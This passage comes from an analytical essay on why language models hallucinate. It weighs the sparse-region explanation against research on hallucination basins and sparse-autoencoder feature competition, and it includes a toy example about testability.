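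This account of hallucination resembles the sparse-region explanation, because when a fact is missing, the hidden state lies far from learned facts. But Liang and colleagues measure distance from memorised facts, which can be large even in a crowded region, as can distance from familiar subjects. Conflicts fit the explanation less well, because the model has learned the fact but still gives a wrong answer with low entropy.

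Two other papers report that false answers have their own basins. According to *Hallucination Basins* (2026), hidden states for simple factual questions can collapse into a single basin where the output no longer depends on the context. That output seems much like a default answer. Questions that invite misconceptions produce several basins, each with a different confident answer. Pushing the hidden states of factual answers towards these basins made hallucination more likely.

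*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and false answers to the same prompt. Both start from the same hidden state and separate when the model samples the first token. Disturbing a correct answer at a single step made it false in 87.5% of cases, which the paper interprets as a wide basin around the false answer.

When two answers start from the same hidden state, the density around that state could explain why the model divided its probability between them, but not why one is true and the other false. We don't need basins to explain why the model continues whichever answer it starts, because later words tend to fit the first token anyway.

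### Competing and overactive features

Studies with sparse autoencoders also suggest that some errors involve competition between features. *Ghost Tracks* follows features from layer to layer and finds that true answers tend to have one dominant feature, while false ones tend to have several competing features. A detector based on this pattern had an AUROC of 0.903 for Phi-2, but only 0.722 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and correlational, so the competition may be a sign of uncertainty rather than the cause of the error.

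*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports, by contrast, that a few very active features account for most of the difference between hallucinated and factual samples in Gemma 2 9B. The paper measures this difference using "potential energy", the squared distance between a sample's features and the average features of factual samples. The difference between the two groups' averages was negligible in the early layers but 1.64 standard deviations in the late ones.

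This result places false answers further from the centre, but it doesn't show that they lie in sparser regions. The centre comes from samples that the researchers had already labelled as factual, so distance from it doesn't measure sparsity. The same is true of Vazhentsev and colleagues' distance from correct answers.

A single feature can also strongly affect a squared distance. If one feature is 10 units above its average, it adds 100 to the total, while 30 features that are each off by 1 unit together add only 30. A high energy may therefore come from one association that is too strong, which could be the kind of error Bhatia and colleagues describe.

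### Could the rare subject still be in a sparse region?

The best reply for a defender of the sparse-region explanation is that a region can be well populated overall but sparse around the hidden states for a particular question. Many training texts mention Elon Musk and very few mention Elon Ganor. Hidden states for questions about Ganor may therefore lie in a small gap near the many states for Musk, and the model may answer those questions with what it learned about Musk.

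As a toy example, suppose 1,000 hidden states from texts about Musk are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 on a line, and the only training text about Ganor produced a state at 1.1. A new question about Ganor produces a state at 1.2. That state's tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.21 away, compared with 0.005 for a state in the middle of the Musk group. The defender is right that the question's state is in a sparser region than that of a typical question about Musk.

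Suppose another person, equally rare in training, has no famous namesake. A question about this person produces a state at 5, where the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 4 away. If low density causes confabulation, the model should invent answers more often at 5 than at 1.2. If a common neighbour is the main cause, it should give false answers more often at 1.2. Researchers can therefore test the reply if they decide in advance how to measure density.

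The explanation stops being testable if its defender counts only hidden states from texts about Ganor. Every rare subject is then in a sparse region by definition, so the second link of the explanation repeats the first. It is also untestable if the defender can choose the coordinates afterwards, because Le Lan and Dinh's theorem implies that some change of coordinates will make almost any set of errors look isolated. The defender also can't count errors at 5 as evidence for sparsity in general and errors at 1.2 as evidence for local sparsity, because then no error could count against the explanation.
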